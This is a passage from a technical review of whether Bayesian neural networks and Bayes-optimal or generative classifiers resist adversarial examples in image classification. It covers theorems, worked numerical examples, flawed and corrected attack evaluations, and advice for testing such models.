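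where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the actual prediction is from the target. If $\pi_A$ gives all its probability to "truck", this is the ordinary attack that makes "truck" as likely as possible. If clean pictures of trucks usually get 97%, the attacker can ask for 97%. The same method can push uncertainty up on harmless images, so that the system refuses them.

The attack needs only samples from the posterior, so it also works on approximate Bayesian models. The gradient involves a ratio of two averages over the posterior, and simply plugging in sample averages would give a biased estimate. Arce and colleagues remove the bias by combining estimates from different numbers of samples. They call PGD+ a heuristic and offer their method as a more principled replacement, and they report that it was notably effective against predictive uncertainty. A detector that asks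 how spread out the prediction is has no extra information once the attacker controls the whole prediction. (Mutual information still depends on how the individual networks differ, but an attacker who can draw those networks can include it in the objective too.)

Keeping the posterior secret gives limited protection. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018), the group behind the hopeful Gaussian process results reversed their view. They optimised images until a Gaussian process misclassified them with high confidence and low uncertainty. Bayesian neural networks that had not been used to make the images also misclassified them with high confidence and low uncertainty. Confident adversarial examples made on ordinary networks did not have this effect. The group concluded that different Bayesian models learn similar patterns of uncertainty, so an attacker can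 make adversarial images on one and use them against another.

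## Would an ideal Bayesian classifier be robust?

Every detector in those tests used an approximate posterior, so the failures could be due to the approximation rather than the Bayesian approach itself. The most exact method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, also did best. Theorems and small models give some idea of what fully exact inference would do.

### Gal and Smith's two conditions

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that a Bayesian network has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. It must be invariant to every transformation that preserves an image's class, such as shifting a dog sideways. It must also have high epistemic uncertainty about every input that isn't close to a training image or a transformed version of one.

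Their definition of an adversarial example requires confidence. It covers meaningless images that get a confident label, and slightly altered images that get a confident label different from the original's. A network that calls an altered dog "cat" with a probability of 51% has not been fooled in this sense. With two classes and 90% as the threshold for confidence, the proof goes like this:

1. Add every transformed version of every training image to the training set. The set may become infinite, but nobody has to train on it, because a network with the right invariances treats each version like the original.
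2. Assume that every network in the posterior gives the right class a probability of exactly 1 on this whole set. Their average then does the same.
3. The average prediction changes continuously with the image, so each point in the set has a ball around it in which the right class keeps more than 90%.
4. Outside all the balls, the second condition requires mutual information above 0.47 bits, which is the entropy of a 90–10 prediction. Total uncertainty is at least as large, so neither class can get more than 90%.
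5. Every possible input is therefore either inside a ball, where the answer is confident and right, or outside, where it is not confident.

The proof is valid, but the second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it requires low confidence wherever the network isn't already known to be right. Invariance mainly keeps the network useful, because a lookup table that recognises its training images and rejects everything else also has no adversarial examples. On the two-sphere task of Gilmer and colleagues, an ideal network without invariances would reject nearly every new point, while one that ignores rotations needs only one training point per sphere.

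Continuity also doesn't guarantee a minimum size for the balls. If they are tiny, an attacker can push almost any photograph out of its ball and make the system refuse to classify it. Gal and Smith don't count such a refusal as an adversarial example, but someone who needs the photograph labelled would.

Gal and Smith acknowledge that they did not prove that such a network exists, and that it is very difficult to define the right transformations for real data. Checking the conditions for a real network would require listing every change that preserves an image's class, then showing that uncertainty is high at every input those changes don't reach. They argue that low error on test images is evidence of sensible invariances. That is reasonable for the variation found in test images, but an attacker can choose inputs outside that variation.

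Their experiments used artificial digit images whose probabilities they could calculate. Images became less probable as an attack altered them, and the mutual information of a network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was higher for less probable images, as the theory requires. They then ran an attack that had won a 2017 competition. At perturbation limits of 0.1 and 0.2, it changed an ordinary network's labels for 52% and 97% of images, but the Bayesian network's labels for only 14% and 32%.

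Those last figures are close to the 10% and 23% for random noise of the same size, which Gal and Smith took as a sign that the attack had failed. But the same noise changed only 3% of the ordinary network's labels, so the Bayesian network was much less stable under harmless changes. A stronger attack would also have averaged each gradient over several networks, as EOT does, instead of computing it from a single newly drawn one.

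Monte Carlo dropout did worse. Its uncertainty had "holes", regions far from the training data where the dropout versions of the network agreed with each other but the networks from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did not. Gal and Smith searched for these holes and made meaningless images that dropout labelled with over 90% confidence in 76% of attempts, though they made only 15 images. They concluded that Bayesian networks need better inference.

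### Bayesian inference on two spheres

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, chose a model simple enough for nearly exact inference. They used the two-sphere task in 500 dimensions with 1,000 training points. Their classifier computes a weighted sum of the squared coordinates, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The correct boundary is a sphere, which requires all 500 weights to be equal.

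With so few points, many ellipsoids separate the training data perfectly. A classifier that uses one of them is wrong wherever that ellipsoid cuts through a sphere. The attacker in this experiment could move anywhere on the correct sphere and looked for the point with the highest probability of the wrong class.

| Method | Average probability of the true class on new points | Highest probability of the wrong class found |
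|---|---|---|
| Single most probable setting | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 100.0% | 96.1% |
| Normal distribution fitted at the posterior's peak | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| Variational inference | 99.1% | 60.6% |
| Markov chain sampling | 97.6% | 55.8% |
| Markov chain sampling, prior with a shared mean | 100.0% | 34.1% |

For Markov chain sampling, the nearly exact method, the worst error had a confidence of only 56%, compared with 99.9% for the single setting. Some of that 56% came from the particular 1,000 samples the attacker faced, since a fresh set of samples gave the same points a confidence of only 20.5%. The normal approximation made no confident errors because its confidence was low for all its predictions.

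The last row shows the effect of the prior. Bekasov and Murray let all 500 weights share an unknown mean, which makes nearly equal weights more plausible. The classifier then became fully confident on new points, and the attacker no longer found any point it got wrong. The data favoured this prior, but the researchers tried it only because they already knew the answer was a sphere, and nobody knows the corresponding symmetry for photographs.

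### When the most accurate classifier is fragile

If a model can represent the true distribution, its Bayesian predictions approach those of the Bayes-optimal classifier as the amount of data grows without limit. When two classes are equally common, this classifier picks the one under which the image is more probable. *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2020) shows when this classifier is robust, counting any change of prediction as a successful attack.

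For two round normal distributions whose centres are far apart compared with their spread, the best classifier's boundary runs halfway between the centres. An attacker has to move almost any point about half the distance between the centres to change its classification, however many dimensions there are. The best classifier is similarly robust in a more realistic model, where each class consists of many thin, flat sheets of equal thickness. As the sheets get thinner, the classifier picks the nearest sheet and withstands changes up to half the smallest distance between sheets of different classes.

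If the thickness differs between classes, the most accurate classifier can be extremely fragile. For example, two classes could be centred on the same point but have standard deviations of 0.001 and 1 along one direction. Their densities are equal 0.0037 from the centre, so the best rule is to choose the first class inside that distance and the second class outside it. This rule is 99.8% accurate, but a change of 0.0037 is enough to move any point of the first class across the boundary. Exact inference on more data would only locate this boundary more precisely.

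Richardson and Weiss then built 12 datasets of faces and three of digits by fitting such sheets to real images and drawing new images from the fitted distributions. Because they knew the distributions, they could compute the best classifier. In the symmetric version, where all sheets had the same thickness, fooling the best classifier for men's and women's faces took an average $L_2$ change of 3.3, which visibly altered the face. After they added one much thicker sheet to each class, a change of 0.9 was enough, which was nearly invisible.

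They also trained convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, on the symmetric data. All 15 networks were accurate but fragile. For smiling faces, the average change needed to alter the classification was 0.86 for the network and 3.14 for the best classifier. Larger networks and up to a million training images did not help. The data allowed a classifier that was both accurate and robust, so the networks' fragility came from how they had learned.

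Fooling a support vector machine, which labels an image by its weighted similarity to selected training images, took a change of 2.23 on the same faces. Richardson and Weiss present this as proof that a robust classifier can be learned from the same data. But the figure may be too high. On the eyeglasses data, the attack failed on 22% of the images that the machine had labelled correctly, even with no limit on the size of the change. Athalye and colleagues list failure under these conditions as a sign of a faulty search.

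The experiments don't show whether the best classifier of real photographs is robust, because Richardson and Weiss built the equal thickness into their artificial data. Networks trained on the symmetric faces lost about five percentage points of accuracy on real faces, so the data were fairly realistic. But a difference in thickness too small to affect accuracy could still move the boundary close to most images.

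### Limits from overlapping classes

Even a classifier designed for robustness cannot be right about two images from different classes if an attacker can turn both into the same image. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this into an exact limit for two equally common classes:

1. Link any two images from different classes that are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so that changes of size $\varepsilon$ can make them identical.
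2. Choose as many linked pairs as possible without using any image twice.
3. Count one unavoidable error per pair. With 2,000 images in each class and 400 pairs, every classifier gets at least 400 of the 4,000 wrong, or 10%.

The limit is exact for the images in the sample, because some classifier reaches it. For one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, adversarial training stopped working beyond an $L_2$ perturbation limit of 1.5, far below the point at which overlap between the classes would force guessing. Under $L_\infty$ perturbation limits, the classes were very well separated. But such estimates tend to be too optimistic, because 2,000 images cover a class thinly and a larger sample would contain more close pairs. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to more than two classes, where three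 or more images can conflict at once.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, calculated a much lower ceiling of 67.49% for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is hard to reconcile with other evidence. If it were a true ceiling at any limit up to 8/255, the best network on RobustBench, at 73.71%, would have to be vulnerable on at least another six percent of images, through adversarial examples that every attack has missed. Yang and colleagues also found no two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes close enough to conflict at 8/255. A ceiling this low must therefore depend on assumptions about images that nobody has sampled.

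Overlap can also make the most accurate classifier differ from the most robust one. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the best robust classifiers for normally distributed classes and shows that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness grows when one class is rarer. Suppose the classes are centred at −2 and +2 with a standard deviation of 1, and 10% of inputs belong to the second. The most accurate boundary is at 0.55, but the best boundary against input changes of up to 1 is at 1.10. Moving the boundary from 0.55 to 1.10 raises accuracy under attack from 91.3% to 93.0% and lowers clean accuracy from 98.8% to 98.1%. The two boundaries would be the same if the classes were equally common.

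Two theoretical papers from 2026 describe this gap more generally. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved that if the set of available classifiers is rich enough, the robust boundary lies within a distance of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal boundary, or of order $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes-optimal boundary is regular enough. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds that, for a range of attack sizes, no method learning from finite data can achieve the best possible learning rate for both clean and attacked inputs.

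### Exact inference with two features

The following example, constructed for this report, shows how exact Bayesian inference can produce a fragile classifier. Each of 60,000 training images has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two features. Feature A is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Feature B is always 0.01 times the label, so it is fully reliable but too faint to see. The model is linear regression with a noise variance of 1, and the sign of its output gives the predicted class.

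If both weights have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $v$, the posterior is also normal, and its mean is

$$\bar w = \left(\begin{pmatrix}60000 & 480\\ 480 & 6\end{pmatrix}+\frac{1}{v}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\right)^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}48000\\ 600\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix holds the sums of products of the features, and the last column holds the sums of each feature times the label.

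With $v = 1$, the mean weights are about 0.25 for A and 68.4 for B, and B's weight has a posterior standard deviation of 0.56. When A agrees with a label of +1, the score is $0.25 + 0.68$, which comes to 0.94 with unrounded values. When A disagrees, the score is still positive, at 0.43, so clean accuracy is 100%. Lowering B by 8/255 reduces the score by 2.14, from 0.94 to −1.21, and the same attack works on every image.

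Averaging doesn't help, because the posterior standard deviation of the attacked score is only 0.017, so practically every plausible setting of the weights gives the wrong class. Refusing uncertain inputs doesn't help either. An attacker who lowers B by 0.02, from 0.01 to −0.01, produces exactly the features of a genuine image from the other class in which A happens to disagree, so no measure of uncertainty can distinguish the two.

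With $v = 0.0001$, large weights are very implausible, and the mean weights are about 0.69 for A and 0.03 for B. Clean accuracy falls to 90%, but the attack fails because an 8/255 change moves the score by less than 0.001 when applied to B and by only 0.02 when applied to A. By the pairing argument, no classifier can do better than 90% here under attacks of this size. Bhagoji and colleagues make the general point for normally distributed classes that an attacker can completely erase features smaller than the perturbation limit.

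Both posteriors follow exactly from Bayes' rule, and neither the prior with variance 1 nor the data gave any reason to distrust B. Robustness has to come from the prior, the data or the model of how the data arise.

It can come from the data if we add a copy of each training image with the same label but the sign of B reversed. B is then unrelated to the label, and the weights are 0.80 and 0 even with $v = 1$. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) includes the attacker in the model instead. It assumes that each training image has a hidden attacked version and averages over what that version might be.

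A prior that only makes large weights less plausible gives limited protection, because enough data can overcome it. With 600 million images instead of 60,000, the prior with $v = 0.0001$ again gives weights of 0.25 and 68.4. Choosing the prior to fit the data would make things worse. Because B really does predict the labels, the 60,000 labels are about $10^{4400}$ times more probable under the prior that leads to the fragile classifier.

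### A prior closer to human perception

A Bayesian can answer that $v = 1$ was a bad prior. People wouldn't base a decision on a pattern too faint to see, and a prior that reflected this would rule out large weights on B. This is a good reply, and the two-sphere experiment supports it, because a better prior there produced both confidence and robustness.

The prior also has the most influence where an attacker is most likely to look. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, points out that a Bayes-optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if the data fill the whole input space, but can have them otherwise. Photographs occupy a tiny part of that space. Outside that part, there are no labels to correct the classifier, so its answers depend on how the prior extends the pattern.

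But nobody knows how to write the prior down for photographs. We know which feature is B in the example, but the faint patterns in a photograph are spread over thousands of pixel values, and nobody has a list of them. Penalising large weights would discourage the classifier from relying on any of these patterns, but this protects only against changes that are small in some norm. A prior that also covered tilts and shifts would have to meet Gal and Smith's first condition, which requires a list of transformations that nobody has.

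*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) suggests that current networks may be far from matching human perception. It links their low robust accuracy to the high dimension of their perceptual manifolds, roughly the sets of images that a network classifies as a given thing. Correcting this mismatch with a prior would require translating human judgements about altered images into probabilities for millions of weights, none of which has a meaning that a person could judge on its own. The prior would also have to be strong enough to outweigh a large dataset in which the invisible patterns predict the label.

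## The claim that averaging over a posterior removes adversarial directions

In some input directions, the training data don't constrain how a network responds, so only the prior does. If one corner pixel is black in every training image, the data don't show how a brighter corner should affect the label, and networks that fit the data equally well may respond to it differently. An attacker can exploit a single network that responds strongly, but averaging over the posterior might cancel these responses.

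*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a theorem and supported it with experiments. Later papers often treated the robustness of BNNs as well known, so Feng and colleagues decided to check it.

### From zero loss to a zero average gradient

The 2020 argument is about very large networks trained on unlimited data:

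1. Such a network has zero loss everywhere on the data manifold. Moving an image along the manifold leaves the loss at zero, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Whatever gradient remains is at right angles to the manifold.
2. Suppose this remaining gradient is $v$ at some image. Then another network exists that gives the same answers everywhere on the manifold but has the gradient $-v$ at that image. To construct it, add to the original network a function that is zero on the manifold and slopes the opposite way off it. A large enough network can represent the sum.
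3. Both networks explain the training data equally well. If the prior favours neither, they have the same posterior probability, and their gradients cancel in the average.

An attack that follows the average gradient then has no direction to move in.

Step 3 has a gap. Every network has an opposite, but the posterior might still give more total probability to networks that slope one way. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, largely the same group, acknowledge this in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022). They call the cancellation in their earlier paper a conjecture and prove it for a narrower case.

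### An example with 3,000 black pixels

Suppose each image has a label of +1 or −1, one input that equals the label, and 3,000 pixels that are black (zero) in every training image. In a linear classifier, the data fix the weight of the input that equals the label at about 1. The data contain no information about the other 3,000 weights, so each weight's posterior is the same as its prior, for example a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

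Any single classifier drawn from this posterior is extremely fragile. Its weights have an average absolute size of about 0.8, so an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.03 can move the score by about $0.03 \times 3000 \times 0.8 = 72$, when the clean score is only 1. But the exact posterior average has zero weight on every black pixel, so changing those pixels doesn't affect its score.

This depends on the prior being symmetric around 0. If its mean were 0.1, every classifier would still have an opposite, but the two would generally not be equally probable. Each weight would average 0.1, and the attacker could move the average score by 9.

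Averaging also requires many samples. If the system averages a fixed set of 1,000 classifiers, the weights don't cancel completely, and an attacker who knows the set can still move the score by about 2.3. Protection against that attacker would take more than 5,000 classifiers. A system that draws new classifiers for every image needs fewer, because the attacker can't know which weights won't cancel.

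Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, studied this last situation, where the attacker computes a gradient from one random set of networks and the system classifies with another. They proved a sufficient condition for the attack to fail, which explains why networks are more robust when the average gradient is short and the individual gradients vary a lot, so random sampling gives some protection. They also explained why attacks become stronger when the attacker averages over more networks. In the black-pixel example, averaging over more networks would not help the attacker against a freshly drawn set, because the true average gradient is zero. It does help against real BNNs, so their average gradient is probably not zero.

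### The exact result for Gaussian processes

Bortolussi and colleagues closed the gap in step 3 for Gaussian processes. After training, the mean prediction of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum of similarities to the training images:

$$m(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, the kernel $k$ measures similarity, and the numbers $\alpha_i$ depend only on the training data. The theorem assumes that the clean image and all training images lie in a linear subspace, such as the set of all images in which the same 3,000 pixels are black. An attack at right angles to this subspace adds a change $v$ with $v\cdot x_i = 0$ for every training image.

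For a dot-product kernel, $k(x,x_i) = g(x\cdot x_i)$, we get

$$(x+v)\cdot x_i = x\cdot x_i + v\cdot x_i = x\cdot x_i.$$

No similarity changes, so the mean prediction stays the same however large $v$ is.

For a Gaussian kernel with width $\ell$, $k(x,x_i) = e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\ell^2}$, Pythagoras' theorem gives $\|x+v-x_i\|^2 = \|x-x_i\|^2+\|v\|^2$. Every similarity therefore shrinks by the same factor:

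$$m(x+v) = e^{-\|v\|^2/2\ell^2}\; m(x).$$

The factor is positive, so the prediction keeps its sign and the classifier assigns the same label. If the length of $v$ equals the kernel's width, a score of 0.80 falls to 0.49, so the classifier becomes less sure, as a Bayesian would hope.

A BNN with independent normal priors on its weights becomes a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide, so the theorem carries over to networks. But the kernel of a wide network also depends on the length of $x$. Adding a perpendicular perturbation $v$ changes the squared length from $\|x\|^2$ to $\|x\|^2+\|v\|^2$. For small $v$ this change is negligible, and the gradient is still zero. A larger $v$ changes the similarities by different factors for different training images, so the sum can change sign. For wide networks, the theorem therefore limits only the slope at the clean image, and an attack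 of a given size may still succeed.

Bortolussi and colleagues checked the result on a problem with two inputs where all the data lie on a straight line. In a network with 512 hidden units, the average slope at right angles to the line was 0.123 after ordinary training and between 0.013 and 0.048 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, depending on the assumed noise. The slope along the line fell much less, from 1.5 to about 1.2 to 1.3. So a network of finite width can show most of the cancellation when the data meet the assumption.

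### Where the guarantee stops

Photographs do not meet the assumption. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 have 3,072 values each, and photographs vary at least slightly in every direction, so the smallest linear subspace that contains them all is almost certainly the whole space. No direction is then at right angles to it, so the theorem is true but has no directions to apply to. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest that the cancellation may still hold approximately on a curved manifold, because with many kernels only nearby training images affect a prediction, and a small enough piece of a curved sheet is nearly flat. This is reasonable, but they don't prove it or estimate the size of the error.

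The theorem also doesn't cover changes within the subspace. In the earlier example with two features, the training data varied along the faint feature B, so nearly every plausible classifier gave B a large positive weight, and averaging didn't cancel those weights out. Non-robust features in photographs are like B, since they help to predict the labels.

Even a gradient of exactly zero does not guarantee robustness. Suppose the score depends on a change $v$ to one pixel as $1 - 10{,}000\,v^2$. The slope at $v = 0$ is zero, but at $v = 0.03$ the score is −8. PGD usually starts from a random point in the norm ball, where the slope need not be zero, and an attack without gradients can try $v = 0.03$ directly. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only gradient-based attacks. They also point out that only the average gradient vanishes, and that individual networks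 drawn from the posterior can still have large gradients.

Finally, real networks have finite width and an approximate posterior. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to the ideal case.

### The experiments that seemed to confirm it

Carbone and colleagues trained BNNs on MNIST and FashionMNIST with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and with variational inference. They attacked 500 images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, estimating each gradient from 250 posterior samples. For comparison, they changed every pixel by $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ at random. The table shows the accuracy on the perturbed images.

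| Data | Approximation to the posterior | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST | Variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST | Variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random changes did more harm than either attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients had cancelled. But it is also a sign of gradient masking, because the random changes caused errors that PGD, a gradient attack, had missed. Athalye and colleagues had listed this sign two years earlier. On MNIST, Carbone and colleagues' HMC networks were about 95% accurate on clean images and 97% accurate under PGD, so the attack had no measurable effect.

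Carbone and colleagues also plotted the average gradient, which shrank as they averaged over more networks. This is weak evidence for cancellation, because the average of many differing gradients always shrinks at first. Going from 1 sample to 100 cuts the random part by a factor of ten whether or not the true average is zero. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient component, so a small gradient can still give an effective attack, as Carbone and colleagues note.

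In a larger experiment, they trained more than 1,000 networks and found that more accurate HMC networks were also more robust, while ordinary networks showed the opposite trend. But they measured robustness only with FGSM, so a network whose gradients are unusable would count as very robust.

The 2022 results are much less striking. On MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, accuracy under PGD was 86.4% for HMC, 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for an ordinary network. On FashionMNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the figures were 63.9%, 58.1% and 41.0%. The HMC networks still had a clear lead, but they were less accurate on clean images, with 91.4% on MNIST compared with 98.4% for the ordinary network. Some of the lead may come from a smoother fit rather than cancellation. According to Feng and colleagues, Arno Blaas and Stephen Roberts found such a trade-off in a variational BNN, where narrow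 priors made the network more robust but unable to fit the data, while wide priors let it fit the data but made it less robust.

### Attacks that don't use the gradient

If BNNs resist only because their gradients are useless, an attack without gradients should do better. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested this. Wicker and Laurenti had also worked on the original theorem. Their most successful attack was a genetic algorithm:

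1. Draw a number of random changes within the limit.
2. Add each one to the image and record the loss of the BNN's average prediction.
3. Repeatedly pick two changes at random and keep the one with the higher loss.
4. Combine the survivors with each other, alter some of them at random, and go back to step 2.

On MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, HMC networks kept about 95% accuracy under PGD. The genetic algorithm was up to 40% more effective than PGD against them, and up to 30% on FashionMNIST. Attacking the BNN with examples built against an ordinary network trained to imitate it also worked considerably better than PGD on MNIST. Both attacks use less information about the BNN than PGD does, so their success is another sign of gradient masking.

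Yuan and colleagues read the result as support for the theorem, since the gradient was uninformative. They add that the BNNs were still more robust than ordinary networks usually are. For cruder approximations of the posterior on FashionMNIST, PGD was the best attack, which fits the idea that a poor approximation leaves a usable average gradient. However, their PGD took only five steps, and adversarial examples still existed, whatever made the gradients useless.

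Bortolussi and colleagues report that BNNs also resisted ZOO, a gradient-free attack. But ZOO estimates the gradient from how the output changes when the image is altered slightly, so it can fail wherever the gradient is unusable. Yuan and colleagues found ZOO about as weak as PGD against HMC networks on MNIST.

### Why the original attacks failed

Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found a more ordinary reason for the missing gradients. The code had two problems besides the double softmax, which also affected the detection experiments.

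One was that the networks produced such large logits that rounding reduced the gradient to zero for many images, as it had with defensive distillation. Feng and colleagues used the same remedy as before, dividing the logits by 100 to compute the attack and then testing the resulting images on the original network.

Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, had already met this problem in networks based on those of Carbone and colleagues. These networks were so confident that no gradient could be calculated from their probabilities, and the researchers instead used the C&W loss, which uses the logits. They also found that a single network with the posterior's mean weights was a good substitute target. On MNIST, FGSM images made on this network fooled the BNN about as well as images made by averaging over five sampled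 networks, and took about a quarter of the time to make. Such an attack would achieve nothing in the black-pixel example, where the mean weights are zero. Its success on real BNNs suggests that much of the adversarial direction remains after averaging.

The other problem was what the code averaged. A BNN labels an image by its average prediction, so an attacker should compute the loss of that average. The code computed the loss of each sampled network separately and averaged the gradients. If network $i$ gives the true class the probability $p_i$ and its loss is $-\log p_i$, the two gradients for $n$ networks are

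$$\underbrace{-\frac1n\sum_i \frac{\nabla p_i}{p_i}}_{\text{average of the gradients}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{-\frac{1}{\bar p}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i \nabla p_i}_{\text{gradient for the average prediction}},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. The expression on the left multiplies each network's contribution by $1/p_i$, so networks that the attack has already fooled count the most. The one on the right weights all networks equally.

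For example, suppose there are two classes, and network A gives the true class 98% while network B gives it 10%. The average is 54%, so the BNN is still right. Brightening one pixel would lower A to 88% and raise B to 12%, and the average would drop to 50%, a tie between the classes. This raises the loss of the average prediction from 0.62 to 0.69. But the average of the two losses falls from 1.16 to 1.12, because B's 2-point gain reduces its loss by more than A's 10-point drop increases A's. An attacker who follows the averaged gradients would therefore darken the pixel and make the BNN more accurate.

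This makes no difference in the theorem's ideal limit, because every sampled network gives the true class a probability of 1 and all the weights are equal. It matters when the networks disagree, as they do during an attack.

### The accuracy that remained

With these errors corrected, PGD reduced the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST from 96% on clean images to 2.19%, compared with the reported 97% under attack. It reduced the variational inference network's accuracy from 97% to 0.07%, compared with the reported 93.8%.

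The figures before and after are not directly comparable, because Carbone and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 15 PGD steps, while Feng and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 40 steps. Part of the fall therefore comes from tripling the limit, though it is unclear how much. However, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ is the usual limit for MNIST, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues remains robust there.

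Feng and colleagues accept the theorem. They write that the theoretical considerations are correct but don't seem to explain what happens in real networks.

They found similar faults in "Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization" (2021), in which Jiaru Zhang and colleagues added a training penalty meant to make BNNs more robust. The test code computed each gradient from a single randomly drawn network. It also used a PGD step thousands of times larger than the perturbation limit, so every step pushed each pixel to one end of its permitted range. At a limit of 0.16, where the paper claimed the largest benefit, correcting the attack lowered accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 4.2%. Yutian Pang and colleagues and Adaku Uchendu and colleagues also reported in 2021 that BNNs were more robust than ordinary networks, but neither group released code that others could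 check.

### Bayesian and ordinary networks side by side

The most useful test compares BNNs directly with ordinary networks at the usual limits. Feng and colleagues trained their own BNNs with four kinds of inference, along with ordinary networks of the same design. They used a small four-layer network for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and the larger ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under the 40-step PGD attack from their detection tests.

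| Training | MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | FashionMNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.6% | 6.7% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Variational inference | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Function-space variational inference | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary training | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

Averaging over these posteriors gave no visible protection. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the BNN look nearly twice as robust on CIFAR-10, with accuracy under attack of 43.9% for function-space variational inference and about 24% for the ordinary network.

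A benefit could still exist at smaller limits, where the theorem is more relevant because the image stays closer to the point with zero gradient. Feng and colleagues tried a range of smaller limits and found no marked advantage for BNNs, but these results varied a lot with the random seed and training settings, so a modest benefit would be hard to see. In his 2021 Oxford doctoral thesis, Blaas had similarly found that an HMC network and an ordinary network were equally easy to fool on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

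Neither side tested anything close to the exact posterior of a large network. The HMC network whose gradients Carbone and colleagues plotted had about 1.8 million weights, well beyond the few hundred thousand that Feng and colleagues consider practical for HMC. Feng and colleagues' own network had about 100,000 weights, but the runs they describe were short. They drew 100 samples after 100 warm-up samples, with 20 steps of size 0.001 for each. If the simulated particle has its usual random speed of about 1, then apart from any pull from the data, a weight moves only about 0.02 between samples. Over 100 samples, such moves in random directions add up to about 0.2, so the samples may cover only a small part of the posterior. That weakens their test as evidence about exact inference, but not as evidence about the BNNs people can build.

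### Rules for testing a Bayesian network

Feng and colleagues turned the errors they had found into advice for anyone who tests a BNN:

1. Attack the loss of the average prediction instead of the average loss.
2. Check whether the model returns probabilities or logits, so that the attack doesn't apply softmax twice.
3. Set normalisation layers to their normal mode, but leave dropout and other random parts switched on.
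4. Watch the gradients during the attack. They should never vanish.
5. Raise the perturbation limit to see whether the model can be broken. If it breaks, check for gradient masking. If it still holds, try attacking a single network with weights from the posterior, or a few fixed samples.
6. If PGD fails, try AutoAttack.
7. Design the attack for the whole system, including any rule for refusing uncertain images.

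Images made by attacking a few fixed posterior samples show that a BNN is vulnerable only if they also fool its full average prediction. In the black-pixel example, an attacker can easily break any ten fixed classifiers even though the exact average is safe.

Feng and colleagues published their results in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, and the original group does not appear to have replied. Later tests have also relied on approximate posteriors. In 2025, Arce and colleagues used variational inference in their classification experiment on MNIST. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) also uses variational networks, which it tests with 50-step PGD and PGD+, but it aims to add an explicit model of the attacker to training. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have attacked a near-exact posterior over a network large enough to classify colour photographs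 well.

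## Classifying images with generative models and Bayes' rule

A generative classifier uses Bayes' rule without any posterior over weights. From a model of the images in each class, it computes the probability of each class given an image $x$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_c p(x\mid c)\,p(c)}.$$

Here $p(x\mid y)$ is the likelihood, the probability of $x$ among images of class $y$, and $p(y)$ is the share of all images that belong to class $y$.

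For example, suppose 40% of the pictures a system receives show cats and 60% show dogs. For one picture, the cat model gives a likelihood of $3\times10^{-9}$ and the dog model $1\times10^{-9}$. Multiplying each likelihood by that animal's share gives 1.2 and 0.6 (in units of $10^{-9}$), and dividing each by their sum of 1.8 gives 67% for "cat" and 33% for "dog". A second picture might have likelihoods of $3\times10^{-20}$ and $1\times10^{-20}$. It also gets 67% for "cat", but its total probability is a hundred billion times smaller, so the system can reject it as unlike either animal.

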